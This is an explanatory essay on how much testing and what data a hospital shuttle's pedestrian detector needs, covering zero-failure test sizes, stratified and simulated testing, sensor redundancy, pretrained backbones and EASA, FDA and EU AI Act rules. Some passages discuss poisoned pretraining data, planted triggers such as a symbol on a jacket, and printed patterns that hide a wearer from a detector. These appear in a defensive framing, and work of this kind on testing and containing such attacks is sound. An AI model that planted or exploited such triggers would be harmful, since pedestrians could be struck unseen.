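It is tempting to count frames instead of encounters, because there are so many more of them. Suppose the claim is that the detector misses a person in fewer than one frame in 10,000. The test consists of clips with m frames each, the outcome of each frame has variance σ², and any two frames in a clip have correlation r. The number of failures in a clip then has a variance made up of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

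mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)r].

If the frames were independent, the variance would be only mσ². The factor in square brackets is the design effect, and the engineers have to multiply the number of frames by it to get the same precision. For clips of 100 frames with a correlation of 0.5, it is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5. The engineers therefore need about 1.5 million frames instead of 30,000, in some 15,000 clips, because each clip gives only as much precision as about two independent frames.

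The design effect concerns variance, but it also gives a safe number of clips for a test that finds no failures. The hardest case for such a test is when failing frames come in groups of about 50, because only one clip in 5,050 then contains any failures. The test then needs three times 5,050 clips, which is again about 15,000.

At 30 frames per second, 1.5 million frames is 14 hours of video, which has to consist of 15,000 separate clips. The shuttle could record 14 hours in a day, but most frames would show the same few people or an empty path.

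The engineers also have to guess the correlation, since a test with no failures can't show how failures cluster. The cautious choice is r = 1, which counts each clip once and brings the requirement back to 30,000 encounters. Even encounters are not fully independent if they share a volunteer, a broken lamp or a wet lens. With 50 encounters per evening and a correlation of 0.02 between them, the design effect is 1.98, so the crew needs about twice as many encounters, preferably spread over many short evenings rather than a few long ones.

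### The argument that no test set is large enough

All these numbers depend on the assumption that the recordings are a random sample of what the shuttle will meet. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction: Why You Will Never Have Enough Images* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) argues that image test sets almost never are random samples. The makers of a dataset usually choose some categories and fill each one with whatever a search engine or a camera crew supplies. Statisticians call this quota sampling. The shuttle's staged encounters are a quota sample too, because the crew decides how many wheelchair users to record at night but doesn't pick them at random.

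For n test images from a population of N, the expected squared error of the measured accuracy is

E[ρ²] × (N − 1)/n × (1 − n/N) × σ²,

where σ² is the variance in accuracy between images, and ρ is the correlation between whether an image is in the test set and whether the model handles it correctly. In a random sample, E[ρ²] is 1/(N − 1), so the error shrinks to about σ²/n. For a non-random sample, the only general guarantee is that E[ρ²] is at most n/(N − n). With this value n cancels out, and the error can be as large as σ² however many images the engineers test.

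Nobody can estimate ρ from the test set alone, because that would require knowing how the model performs on the images left out of it. Goldman and Tsotsos cite a non-random survey of 250,000 people that was no more accurate than a random sample of ten.

The bound is correct, but it has to allow for the worst possible collection, such as one that happens to omit every image the model fails on. It therefore doesn't prove Goldman and Tsotsos's suggestion that measured accuracy is usually far off. Their empirical evidence is stronger. For example, ImageNet classifiers did much worse on a new test set that other researchers had assembled by the same procedure as the original.

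They also claim that an estimate within five percentage points requires testing at least half the population. This assumes that the correlation stays at 0.1 however small the test set is. But by their own limit on ρ, the correlation can only be 0.1 if the test set contains at least about 1 percent of the population. With a billion images from a population of 10²⁰, it could not exceed about three in a million. Even a correlation that small can ruin the estimate, so their general warning is still valid even though the figure of one half is not.

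For the hospital, it matters more which population is being sampled. Goldman and Tsotsos are concerned with tasks such as recognising household objects anywhere, for which the number of possible images is astronomical. The shuttle will only encounter people on one route, through one camera. Goldman and Tsotsos concede that a single site can provide a random sample, and their example is also a hospital. If X-rays change little from year to year, all the X-rays taken there in one year can serve as a random sample for that hospital, but not for neighbouring hospitals.

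The shuttle could do the same by recording every encounter for several months with a safety driver on board, and the engineers could then label a random sample. A web collection can't provide such a sample, because scenes that nobody posted have no chance of being included. The result would hold only while the lamps, the route and the mix of patients stay roughly the same.

Goldman and Tsotsos recommend examining how a model reaches its decisions instead of measuring its accuracy. This might reveal that a detector relies on the contrast between clothes and tarmac, but someone still has to choose the test images.

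### Testing each condition separately

A random selection from ordinary operation contains few of the rare encounters. The standard solution is a stratified test, in which the engineers test each condition separately and weight the results by how often the condition occurs. In this invented example, the detector had no failures in any of the four conditions:

| Condition | Share of encounters | Clean test encounters | Upper limit on failure rate | Contribution to overall limit |
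|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, elsewhere | 93.1% | 6,000 | 0.05% | 0.047% |
| Walking, unlit path at night | 4.9% | 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.005% |
| Mobility aid, elsewhere | 1.9% | 600 | 0.50% | 0.010% |
| Mobility aid, unlit path at night | 0.1% | 300 | 1.00% | 0.001% |

The contributions add up to 0.062 percent, or about one failure in 1,600 encounters. A random sample of the same size, 9,900 encounters, would have lowered the overall limit to 0.03 percent. But it would have included only about ten people with mobility aids on the unlit path, and ten encounters without a failure rule out only failure rates above 26 percent. The stratified test gives a less precise average but more information about the people most at risk.

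The overall limit should not replace the separate limits, because a 100 percent failure rate in the table's last condition would add only 0.1 percentage points to the average.

Weighting corrects for how many encounters the crew staged in each condition, but not for how the staged encounters differ from real ones. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to reduce this difference. BMW used it for a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In one example, a crew re-enacts a rare scenario 1,000 times on a test track. Each run uses speeds, positions and angles drawn at random from a distribution that the engineers fitted to data from cars on the road. The shuttle's crew could likewise draw walking speeds, directions and distances from distributions fitted to ordinary footage.

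Werling and colleagues also show why testing one factor at a time is risky. In a made-up data set, they varied four factors that could affect the distance at which a sensor detects another vehicle. The other vehicle's angle seemed not to matter in 100 runs that changed one factor at a time, but it mattered a lot in 96 runs that covered all 16 combinations. The one-at-a-time runs had tested the angle only at low speed, where its effect cancelled out exactly.

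The conditions also need measurable boundaries, so that two people sort the same encounter into the same row. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, derive such boundaries for an automated parking system by working back from the hazard of hitting a pedestrian. They divide rain by centimetres per hour, fog by visibility in metres and light by lux. Boundaries taken from another system may not suit the site, though. Their "twilight" class covers 0.0011 to 10.8 lux, so it would include both a dimly lit path at 5 lux and a nearly black one at 0.01 lux.

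*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) treats the whole ODD as a probability distribution and draws test cases from it at random. If the measured failure rate over n cases is p̂, its margin of error at 95 percent confidence is about 1.96 × √(p̂/n). Measuring a rate of 1 percent to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,600 cases. If there are no failures, the formula wrongly gives a margin of zero, so engineers have to use the zero-failure bound instead. The paper notes that labelling so many cases takes a long time and recommends combining the method with simulation.

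### Looking for failures in a simulator

In a simulator, engineers can stage an encounter in seconds and concentrate on the situations where the model is most likely to fail. This makes the measured failure rate much higher than the rate in operation, so they have to correct it by importance weighting. If a situation x has probability P(x) in operation and Q(x) in the test, they weight each failure in that situation by P(x)/Q(x).

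Suppose half of 1,000 test encounters involve people with mobility aids on the unlit path, but such encounters make up only 0.1 percent of those in operation. Each of them then has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and each of the others has a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. If the detector fails in 50 of the unlit-path encounters and one of the others, the raw failure rate is 5.1 percent, but the weighted rate is (50 × 0.002 + 1 × 1.998)/1,000 = 0.21 percent. The one other failure contributes 20 times as much as the 50 unlit-path failures combined, and without it the estimate would fall to 0.01 percent. A good test therefore concentrates on failures that are also likely in operation.

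In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) tested a neural network that finds the runway in images from an aircraft's forward-facing camera. They generated the images with the flight simulator X-Plane, varying the approach angle and the distance to the runway. They counted an image as a failure if the network missed the runway.

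Their method fits a simple statistical model, the surrogate, to the results so far. For every combination of angle and distance, the surrogate predicts whether the network will fail and how uncertain that prediction is. Each round then tests three new points:

1. One where the surrogate is very uncertain, so that the search doesn't overlook a whole region.
2. One near the predicted boundary between success and failure.
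3. One inside a predicted failure region, chosen at random with a preference for situations that are likely in operation.

Moss and colleagues tested 999 images over 333 rounds, and the network failed on 571 of them, or 57.2 percent. They estimated a failure probability of 0.0058 in operation. At that rate, 999 randomly chosen approaches would produce about six failures. This figure is calculated from their estimate, and they did not run that random test on the runway detector.

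The estimate of 0.0058 comes from the surrogate's predictions over a fine grid of angles and distances, weighted by how likely each point was. Estimates made this way were within 1 percent of the true value on three artificial problems with known answers, but the true value for the runway detector is unknown.

The estimate also depends on the assumed operating distribution. Moss and colleagues assumed approach angles with an average of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5. If, for illustration, the network failed only on approaches steeper than 4.5 degrees, these would make up 0.13 percent of approaches under that assumption, but 2.3 percent if the standard deviation were 0.75. The failure probability would be about 17 times higher with the same network and simulator. Moss and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and recommend learning the distribution from flight data.

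The simulator's realism matters just as much. The paper suggests flying a safe selection of the simulated approaches and comparing the network's outputs in flight with those in simulation. It leaves weather, time of day and different runways for later work, so its figure of 0.0058 doesn't cover failures caused by these.

For the shuttle, a search like this could find the distances, light levels and degrees of occlusion at which the detector starts to miss people. It would probably be less reliable for reflective strips, because a simple simulator may not reproduce how they reflect the headlights back towards the vehicle. The engineers should stage the simulated failures on the real path, and use the simulated failure probability only after checking it against the results.

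### Sharing the error budget with other sensors

A second sensor can detect people the camera misses. Suppose the shuttle also has a lidar-based detector and brakes if either one detects a person. If each fails in 1 percent of encounters and their failures are independent, both fail in 0.01 × 0.01, or one encounter in 10,000. Showing that each detector fails in at most 1 percent of encounters takes 300 encounters without a failure, compared with 30,000 to show the one-in-10,000 rate directly.

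Werling and colleagues work through a similar example with a camera, a lidar and a radar, in which the car brakes if at least two of the three detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians respectively. They estimate each failure probability as (failures + 1)/(encounters + 2), so that a sensor with no misses isn't given a failure probability of zero. This gives 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002, and the probability that at least two fail together is then 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. A team that recorded only whether the whole system failed would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate, roughly 100 times as many.

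The reduction in testing depends on the sensors failing independently, which the 1,000 encounters can't confirm. Suppose one encounter in 10,000 causes two sensors to fail at once. The system's failure probability is then ten times the estimate, but 1,000 encounters have less than a 10 percent chance of including such a case. Werling and colleagues point out that radar and lidar can both fail to separate a stationary object from its background, and they require engineers to model such shared causes. Their example also uses an average estimate, which is less demanding than a 95 percent limit.

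The choice of training data affects how often detectors for different sensors fail together. In the BMW framework, the camera, lidar and radar networks train on separately collected datasets to make simultaneous failures less likely. If the hospital trains its camera and lidar detectors on the same staged evenings, which include no patients on stretchers, both may miss one. A camera detector with broad web pretraining and a lidar detector trained on site data would probably share fewer gaps. The engineers can look for shared gaps by staging the encounters in which one sensor performs worst and counting how often the other also fails.

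### What the training data change in the test

A web-trained detector's training data may include the test images. If the detector has memorised half of a public test set of 300 images, a test with no failures is evidence from only 150, and the upper limit it supports on the failure rate is 2 percent instead of 1. The problem is likely to be worst for rare conditions. There are few public pictures of hospital beds on roads, for example, so the same ones may appear in both training and test sets. Even if the test images were never in the training data, the model's developers may have chosen its settings based on its scores on well-known public tests.

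Testing should use unpublished recordings from the site. The hospital should keep these recordings out of publicity videos and away from outside services that reuse uploaded images for training. Public test sets are still useful for narrowing down candidate models, but their scores should not be used as evidence in the safety case.

If a detector's context-specific training set and its test set follow the same specification, both may omit the same cases. Suppose one encounter in 200 involves reflective clothing, the specification doesn't mention clothing, and the detector misses everyone who wears it. The detector could pass 30,000 staged encounters without a failure and still fail in 0.5 percent of real ones, which is 50 times the claimed limit of 0.01 percent. Measures of test quality may not reveal the gap. Goldman and Tsotsos discuss metrics that count how many of a network's internal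 features a test set activates, and warn that a high count may mean only that the test set has the same biases as the training set.

The remedy here is to take test cases from a source other than the specification. A random, unfiltered sample of 1,000 ordinary encounters would have a 99.3 percent chance of including at least one person in reflective clothing. For conditions too rare to appear in such a sample, a second team can write its own list without seeing the first team's. If one team lists 40 conditions, the other lists 30, and 24 appear on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is 40 × 30/24 = 50. The two lists together contain 46, so about four are probably missing from both. The true number is likely higher, because people tend to forget the same things. Searching a web collection for unusual pedestrians would add ideas from outside the hospital.

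The second team can also search for weaknesses. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, propose adding test images where a coverage measure shows gaps and keeping those that lower the model's score. They applied this to a stop-sign recogniser and a system that marks railway tracks in images, and both scored worse on the enlarged test sets. This is partly because the procedure selects images that lower the score. The method is useful for finding failures, but the engineers should report these results separately from the failure rate in ordinary operation.

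A test set loses its value through repeated use, whatever the training data. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers developers who have already tuned a system to pass the test. The easiest way to do this with a detector is to lower its threshold until it reports people everywhere, so the test must also limit false alarms. Repeated attempts also make a pass more likely. If the engineers test 20 versions that are all exactly at the maximum allowed failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent.

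Retraining a system on its failures also means that those cases can no longer serve as independent tests. Dietterich describes an experiment in which researchers altered the movements of other vehicles in simulation to make a driving system fail, which increased collisions by 376 percent. Retraining with the altered cases brought the collision rate down to 17.7 percent. Testing whether the retrained system is safer in general requires new cases.

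Werling and colleagues recommend restricting the developers' access to the validation data. The shuttle's detector will probably combine web pretraining with site recordings, so its sealed test set should contain both unpublished random footage and staged encounters from the second team's list. If a version fails, the test team can give the developers the recordings it failed on so they can fix the problems, but it then has to record replacements before the next attempt.

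## Using pretrained models whose training data cannot be inspected

A sealed test set works for any detector, regardless of who trained it or on what images. The shuttle's engineers will depend on this because they will probably never see most of the images used to train theirs. OpenAI never published CLIP's training data, and outsiders can't inspect the Instagram images used to train DINOv3. If the hospital buys a finished detector, the engineers may learn little more than the supplier's name and the version number.

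### Software of unknown origin

Safety engineers have long had a similar problem with ordinary software. Many machines run on an operating system or code library that the manufacturer did not write and has no development records for. IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, calls this "software of unknown provenance" and allows it but requires the manufacturer to state what the device needs the software to do, identify the exact version, and check published lists of its faults for any that could cause harm. Engineers also commonly restrict what such software controls, test it inside the finished machine, and add an independent safeguard to catch its failures.

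A team that restricts a pretrained detector to a supposedly non-critical role still needs to check whether its errors could cause serious harm. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) analysed a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises and how easily someone could avoid the harm. Unintended activation of the feature fell into the lowest class, which requires only ordinary quality management, because the driver remains responsible for the car. But if the perception component wrongly reports that the road is suitable, the driver may let go of the wheel at a dangerous moment. When the researchers analysed performance limits instead of faults, they found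 that this could cause severe injuries. They therefore require a second, different way of sensing whether the car is on a permitted road.

A collision with a pedestrian would be hard to avoid because the shuttle has no driver to step in and a patient in a wheelchair can't jump aside. If the engineers give the highest rating to severity, frequency and difficulty of avoidance, the collision falls into the strictest class of ISO 26262. They can reduce the camera detector's role only by changing the design, for example by adding a lidar-based detector that can apply the brakes by itself.

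Keeping the model version fixed is easier. The engineers keep their own copies of the network's weights and the software that prepares the images, and record a hash of each. A detector that runs on the supplier's servers is a poor choice, because the supplier could change it at any time and the test results would then describe a model no longer in use. A fix to a code library may change only a few lines, but retraining can change every parameter, so even after a planned update the count of clean encounters would have to restart from zero.

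With these measures, the safety case can make some claims without the pretraining data, but not others:

| Claim | Can the engineers support it? |
|---|---|
| The detector fails in fewer than one in 100 encounters with wheelchair users on the unlit path | Yes, with 300 staged encounters and no failures |
| The detector in service is the one the engineers tested | Yes, by comparing hashes |
| The shuttle still brakes for most people if the camera detector fails | Yes, by testing with the camera switched off |
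| The test images were not in the pretraining data | Yes, if the engineers recorded them after the model's release or never published them |
| The pretraining data include patients on stretchers | No, but they can measure how often the detector finds such patients |
| Nobody planted a hidden weakness in the pretraining data | No, but they can limit the harm it could do |

Unlike most code libraries, a backbone also comes without a description of what it should do, so engineers have to use their own ODD and tests instead.

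### What aviation regulators ask of a reused model

*Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), a concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), is unusually specific about reused models. It doesn't apply to a hospital shuttle, but the shuttle's engineers could borrow from it.

Before adopting a trained model, a developer should assess whether its intended behaviour, ODD and performance fit the new use, and whether its documentation and licence are adequate. The developer should then identify any functions the new system doesn't need and switch them off. The requirement to switch off functions suits modular software better than a backbone. The shuttle's engineers could remove the half of CLIP that processes text, but they can't switch off its ability to recognise cats, because the same parameters help it recognise many other things.

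If the developer uses a ready-made model without further training, EASA's data objectives apply only to a test set, which the developer has to specify, collect and check. The supplier's documentation can serve as evidence for many of the objectives about training. If it is insufficient, the developer has to meet those objectives in some other way. One of them concerns the stability of the learning algorithm, meaning how much the trained model changes when its training data change. An outsider can hardly determine this for a closed model, because doing so would require retraining the model.

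Fine-tuning adds duties, since the developer must then meet all of EASA's training objectives and nearly all its data objectives. The data objectives refer to the datasets that the developer prepares for the new task, and EASA doesn't say whether the developer must also account for the original pretraining images. If the objectives cover only the new datasets, a web-pretrained backbone could comply. The evidence would be the comparison of ODDs, well-documented fine-tuning and test sets, strict version control and verification results from the new context.

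The guidance also covers moving an approved model to a new place, such as another airport. The developer can reuse much of the earlier evidence but must collect data for whatever differs there and verify the model again. A second hospital that bought the shuttle would likewise need its own recordings.

None of this is binding yet. The 2024 paper covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. In June 2026, EASA published a proposed new issue that also covers advanced automation, where there may be no human present, and took comments until 12 August. Formal rulemaking began with NPA 2025-07, a proposal EASA published on 10 November 2025. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), a second proposal was to follow in 2026.

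In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) writes that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process" behind it. But EASA also bases the amount of evidence needed on how much people rely on the output. A software tool may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently verifies everything it produces. By that principle, the hospital could use a closed commercial model to suggest boxes for its training images, provided that annotators check every image, including those in which the model found nobody.

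EUROCAE and SAE International, which write standards for aviation equipment, are also drafting a joint standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983. Conventional certification relies on tracing each piece of code to a requirement, which is impossible for a network's millions of parameters. The draft went out for public comment in August 2025, and slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) that month gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), posted in June 2026, still lists the standard as under development, and the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gives a target of 31 December 2026. Nobody can yet show that a backbone complies with the standard. Developers can prepare by following EASA's objectives, since EASA expects to use the finished standard when deciding how applicants may meet them.

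### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses pretrained models in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft guidance document it published in January 2025. FDA guidance is not binding, but manufacturers usually follow it because it describes what reviewers expect.

Suppose a company fine-tunes a web-pretrained backbone to find collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. The draft recommends that the company name the pretraining dataset and explain how it obtained the model. If the backbone is CLIP, the company can explain how it obtained the model, but it can say little about the dataset except that OpenAI collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. The company can produce the rest of the evidence itself by describing its own training images, testing the device on patients who represent the intended population at hospitals that supplied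 no training data, and reporting separate results for groups such as older women.

An older FDA document, *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices*, is stricter about conventional software. For the riskiest devices, it recommends auditing how the supplier developed the software, and warns that the software may be unsuitable if this audit is impossible. A reviewer who applied this guidance to a closed backbone could reject it despite good test results.

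### The EU AI Act

Article 10 of the AI Act requires training, validation and test data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. The data must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will operate, as far as its purpose requires. Developers must document where the data came from, examine them for biases that could affect people's health or safety, and identify gaps.

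A web collection alone would probably not satisfy the requirement about the setting. But Article 10 lets developers combine datasets to achieve the required properties, so the hospital's recordings could supply what the web images lack. The Act's rules on technical documentation also require developers to describe any pretrained systems they used, so the legislators evidently did not mean to ban them.

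The duty to examine training data is hard to meet when a pretrained model's data cannot be inspected. The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, which include those of a backbone. Read literally, Article 10 therefore covers the pretraining images too. A developer who starts from LAION's public list can document its origin and audit a sample for bias, but one who starts from a closed model can only pass on the supplier's description and test the finished system for the effects of bias. It is still uncertain whether authorities will accept that. Commercial suppliers of components for high-risk systems must agree in writing to provide the necessary information, but this duty doesn't extend to most free, open-source components.

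The Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. PYMNTS's *EU Publishes Mandatory Template for Disclosing AI Training Data* (2025) reports that this applies to models released after 2 August 2025, while providers of older models have until August 2027. These summaries may not help the shuttle's engineers much. Guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than a certain amount of computation and it can generate language, images or video. A backbone that only turns images into features would probably not count. Even when a model does count, its summary lists the main sources of data and does not show how many wheelchair users appear at night.

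According to the Council of the EU, the high-risk requirements were originally due to apply from August 2026 or August 2027. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review (2026) reports that an amending law, which entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

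The high-risk requirements don't apply directly to cars and aircraft, but regulators have to take them into account when they write new rules under the existing vehicle and aviation laws. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response for aviation. The shuttle's position is less clear, because EU type-approval law for motor vehicles covers only those built to exceed 25 km/h. A slower shuttle might count as machinery, so its manufacturer should find out early which rules apply.

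### The case for keeping commercial models out

The strongest objections to models of unknown origin concern military use, and the AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue that military AI may need to be entirely separate from commercial foundation models. They focus mainly on systems for intelligence, surveillance and choosing targets.

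Their argument starts from traceability, which means documenting everything that goes into a system throughout its development. Military and safety-critical engineering requires it so that engineers can show nobody has compromised any part of the process. Developers of commercial foundation models can't trace all the web pages they used, or all the people who labelled data and rated outputs. Any of these people could have introduced errors, by accident or on purpose.

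The missing records also leave models open to attack. An adversary can poison web data or deliberately give bad ratings during training. Other attacks use crafted inputs to make a finished model fail, and Khlaaf and colleagues argue that such attacks could bypass any fine-tuning or safeguards added for military use. Attackers can also recover training data from a model's outputs alone. Since commercial models are trained on a lot of personal data, an enemy could use them to identify and track people.

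*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that AI companies often substitute general tests of capability, such as puzzle-solving, for established safety practice. In that practice, society first decides how much risk it will tolerate for a stated use, and the safety case then has to meet that limit. Aviation authorities, for example, approve a particular aircraft design against requirements for its kind of operation. General capability tests have no stated use and no agreed risk limit. The paper also warns that military and civilian standards influence each other, so lower standards for military AI could spread to civilian systems.

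Khlaaf and colleagues report that the Israeli military has used foundation models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications when identifying targets in Gaza, although such models are known to be less accurate in Arabic. But they acknowledge that the systems they most closely associate with civilian deaths there, Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, are not foundation models. Those cases are evidence of the harm that unreliable targeting systems can do, but not of a problem specific to web pretraining.

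Some of the argument also applies less to a pedestrian detector than to a chatbot, because outsiders can't query the shuttle's detector and so would find it hard to extract its training data. But they can download the same public backbone and use it to search for a printed pattern that hides the wearer from the detector. A private model would make this search harder.

### Replies and their limits

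One reply is that testing in context measures the model's performance directly. If the detector finds wheelchair users on the unlit path night after night, its training data matter much less. Khlaaf and Myers West would partly agree, since they ask for this kind of testing in place of general benchmarks.

But testing alone can't show that a detector is as reliable as safety standards demand. For functions in constant use, IEC 61508 counts failures per hour, and its lowest safety integrity level allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. With 200 encounters a day, a detector that fails once in 10,000 encounters fails every 1,200 hours, which is about 80 times too often, so other sensors have to provide the remaining reliability. Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce a table of safety integrity levels in which the lowest level allows a function to fail in up to 10 percent of the cases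 where it is needed, and the highest in at most 0.01 percent. A detector with 30,000 clean encounters would qualify for the highest level by these figures, but the standard uses them only for functions needed no more than about once a year.

Testing is also unlikely to reveal a trigger deliberately planted in the pretraining data, such as a particular symbol on a jacket, because the symbol will almost certainly not appear in 30,000 ordinary encounters. Freezing the backbone preserves the robustness it gained from web images, but would probably preserve its response to the trigger too. The better defence is to contain the attack with a separately trained lidar detector, which the symbol is unlikely to affect even if it fools the camera detector.

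Supporters of web pretraining can also object that tracing billions of images would take too long if people had to inspect each one. At ten seconds per image, DINOv3's 1.7 billion images would take 4.7 million hours, or more than 2,300 working years. That is a good reason not to require inspection, but software can still record each image's source, download date and hash, along with every filter the developers applied. These records would not reveal who took a photograph or whether it is harmless, but they would let engineers find and remove images that later turned out to be bad. If a team can't provide even these records, Khlaaf and colleagues could answer that it should not use the model where lives depend on it.

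The most serious reply is that a narrower model with well-documented data may perceive its surroundings less accurately. In the simulated driving tests, networks with web-pretrained features did much better in unfamiliar conditions than networks without pretraining. A hospital that rejected web pretraining to keep its data traceable might get a shuttle that hits more people. Khlaaf and colleagues concede that military-only models would still be inaccurate and vulnerable to data extraction, and they leave open whether such models would be more accurate than commercial ones. Their objection that neural networks can't handle situations outside their training data applies at least as strongly to a narrow model, which was trained on fewer situations.

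Experiments could settle several of these points. The engineers could train one detector from a web-pretrained backbone and another from a smaller, fully documented dataset, fine-tune both on the hospital's recordings, and compare their miss rates in each condition. Researchers could test whether planted triggers survive fine-tuning by poisoning a small backbone, fine-tuning it with and without frozen layers, and testing it on inputs that contain the trigger. They could also give two teams the same detector, give only one access to the pretraining data, and count how many of the detector's weaknesses each team predicts. If access to the data made no difference, the case for disclosure would rest mainly on security and privacy.

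No experiment can determine how much risk is acceptable or who should decide. Khlaaf and Myers West want democratic institutions to set the limits, and they reject average human performance as the standard. Abbaspour and colleagues describe principles used with ISO 21448 under which an automated function should pose no more risk than a competent human driver or the system it replaces. If tests showed that the shuttle was slightly safer than the minibus it replaced, these principles would favour approving it. On Khlaaf and Myers West's view, it would still matter whether anyone had agreed to that level of risk for the patients crossing the road.

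## A procedure for choosing, with worked cases

Once somebody has decided how much risk is tolerable, an engineering team can choose its data in eight steps:

1. State how closed the operating domain is, meaning how rarely the system will meet something that nobody has recorded there.
2. State the tolerable error rate in each condition, and what else would catch an error.
3. Check whether web data exist for the sensor at all.
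4. Collect a small pilot set in the operating context, and set aside an independent test set.
5. Measure how the error falls as the context data grow, with and without web pretraining.
6. Check the rights and provenance of every dataset and pretrained model.
7. Decide separately for pretraining, fine-tuning, testing and runtime monitoring.
8. Write down which evidence from operation would reopen the decision.

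### Before recording the pilot set

The Good–Turing estimate is a simple measure of how closed a domain is. If a team records n ordinary encounters, sorts them into kinds, and finds f kinds that occur exactly once, then about f/n of future encounters will be of a kind it has not yet seen. For example, if the hospital's engineers record 4,000 encounters and 12 kinds occur once, about 0.3 percent of future encounters will be of a new kind, or roughly four a week at 200 encounters a day. The estimate depends on how finely the engineers divide the kinds, so it is most useful for comparing sites or for checking whether a longer recording period has made the site more predictable.

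The tolerable error depends on what else would catch a miss, such as the shuttle's lidar. If nothing would, the team should change the design before it spends money on recordings.

The type of sensor can determine much of the choice. The web has billions of photographs but hardly any raw lidar, radar, thermal or sonar data, and photographs are a poor substitute for some of these. *Object Detection in 20 Years* (2019), a survey, reports that what a network learns from ordinary colour images does not transfer well to depth images or 3D medical scans. For such sensors, outside data usually means research datasets or another operator's recordings, so the comparison of learning curves should use those instead of web photographs.

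Usage rights are also worth checking early, because a licence that forbids commercial use rules out a backbone however well it performs. The hospital also has to check its rights to use its own recordings, since they show patients.

### Measuring the learning curves

A learning curve shows a model's error as a function of the number of training examples. To draw one, the shuttle's engineers could take one image from each of 1,000 pilot encounters. They would train eight detectors on separate sets of 125 images, four on sets of 250, two on sets of 500 and one on all 1,000, with more runs at the smaller sizes because small training sets give erratic results. Doing this both from scratch and from a web-pretrained backbone takes 30 training runs. *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks* (Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) used this scheme for image classifiers and recommends measuring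 the curves on a validation set, so that the real test set stays unused.

In this invented example, n is the number of context images and the miss rate is the fraction of pedestrians whom the detector misses in single images:

miss rate from scratch = 2.0 × n^(−0.35)

miss rate after web pretraining = 0.8 × n^(−0.30)

| Context images | From scratch | Web-pretrained | Images needed from scratch to match the web-pretrained detector |
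|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17.8% | 10.1% | 5,100 |
| 10,000 | 8.0% | 5.0% | 37,000 |
| 1 million | 1.6% | 1.3% | 1.9 million |
| 91 million | 0.3% | 0.3% | 91 million |

The web-pretrained detector performs far better at first, but the context-specific detector improves faster and catches up at about 90 million images. At 200 encounters a day, the shuttle would need more than 1,200 years to collect that many, so the faster improvement does not affect the hospital's choice.

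The last column expresses the value of pretraining as an equivalent amount of context data. With 10,000 context images, pretraining is worth as much as having 3.7 times the data, and with a million, only 1.9 times. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, found a similar effect in language models, where pretraining effectively multiplied the size of the fine-tuning dataset. Hoiem and colleagues found that ImageNet pretraining gave image classifiers a strong advantage on small training sets, though that advantage might disappear with enough data.

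Real detectors don't always show such a large gap. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (2018), He, Girshick and Dollár trained detectors from scratch on COCO that did as well as those pretrained on ImageNet, even with a tenth of the training images. Pretraining mainly saved time. *Benchmarking Detection Transfer Learning with Vision Transformers* (2021) reports that pretraining made training on COCO about four times faster, but that two common kinds of pretraining led to lower accuracy than random starting weights. A larger web collection doesn't always help either. The survey *Deep transfer learning for image classification* (2022) reports that pretraining on a huge set of Instagram pictures improved detection on COCO marginally at best, whereas 300 million images from a different collection, JFT, improved it significantly.

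These results predate DINOv3 and similar backbones, and COCO's photographs are much like those in the pretraining sets, but the results are still a good reason to measure the gap instead of assuming it. If the engineers train both detectors for the same short time, the one trained from scratch will look worse than it is, because it needs several times as many passes through the data.

### What collection costs do to the decision

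Suppose each context image costs one dollar to record and label. On the invented curves, the images needed for three possible targets are:

| Target miss rate | From scratch | Web-pretrained | Saving from pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37,800 | 10,300 | $27,500 |
| 3% | 163,000 | 57,000 | $106,000 |
| 1% | 3.8 million | 2.2 million | $1.5 million |

As the target gets stricter, pretraining saves a smaller share of the images but far more money. If documenting the backbone's origin and guarding against a poisoned one cost the hospital $50,000, pretraining would pay for itself at a target of 3 percent but not at 5 percent. Pretraining also saves collection time. At 200 encounters a day, 57,000 images take about nine months to collect and 163,000 take more than two years.

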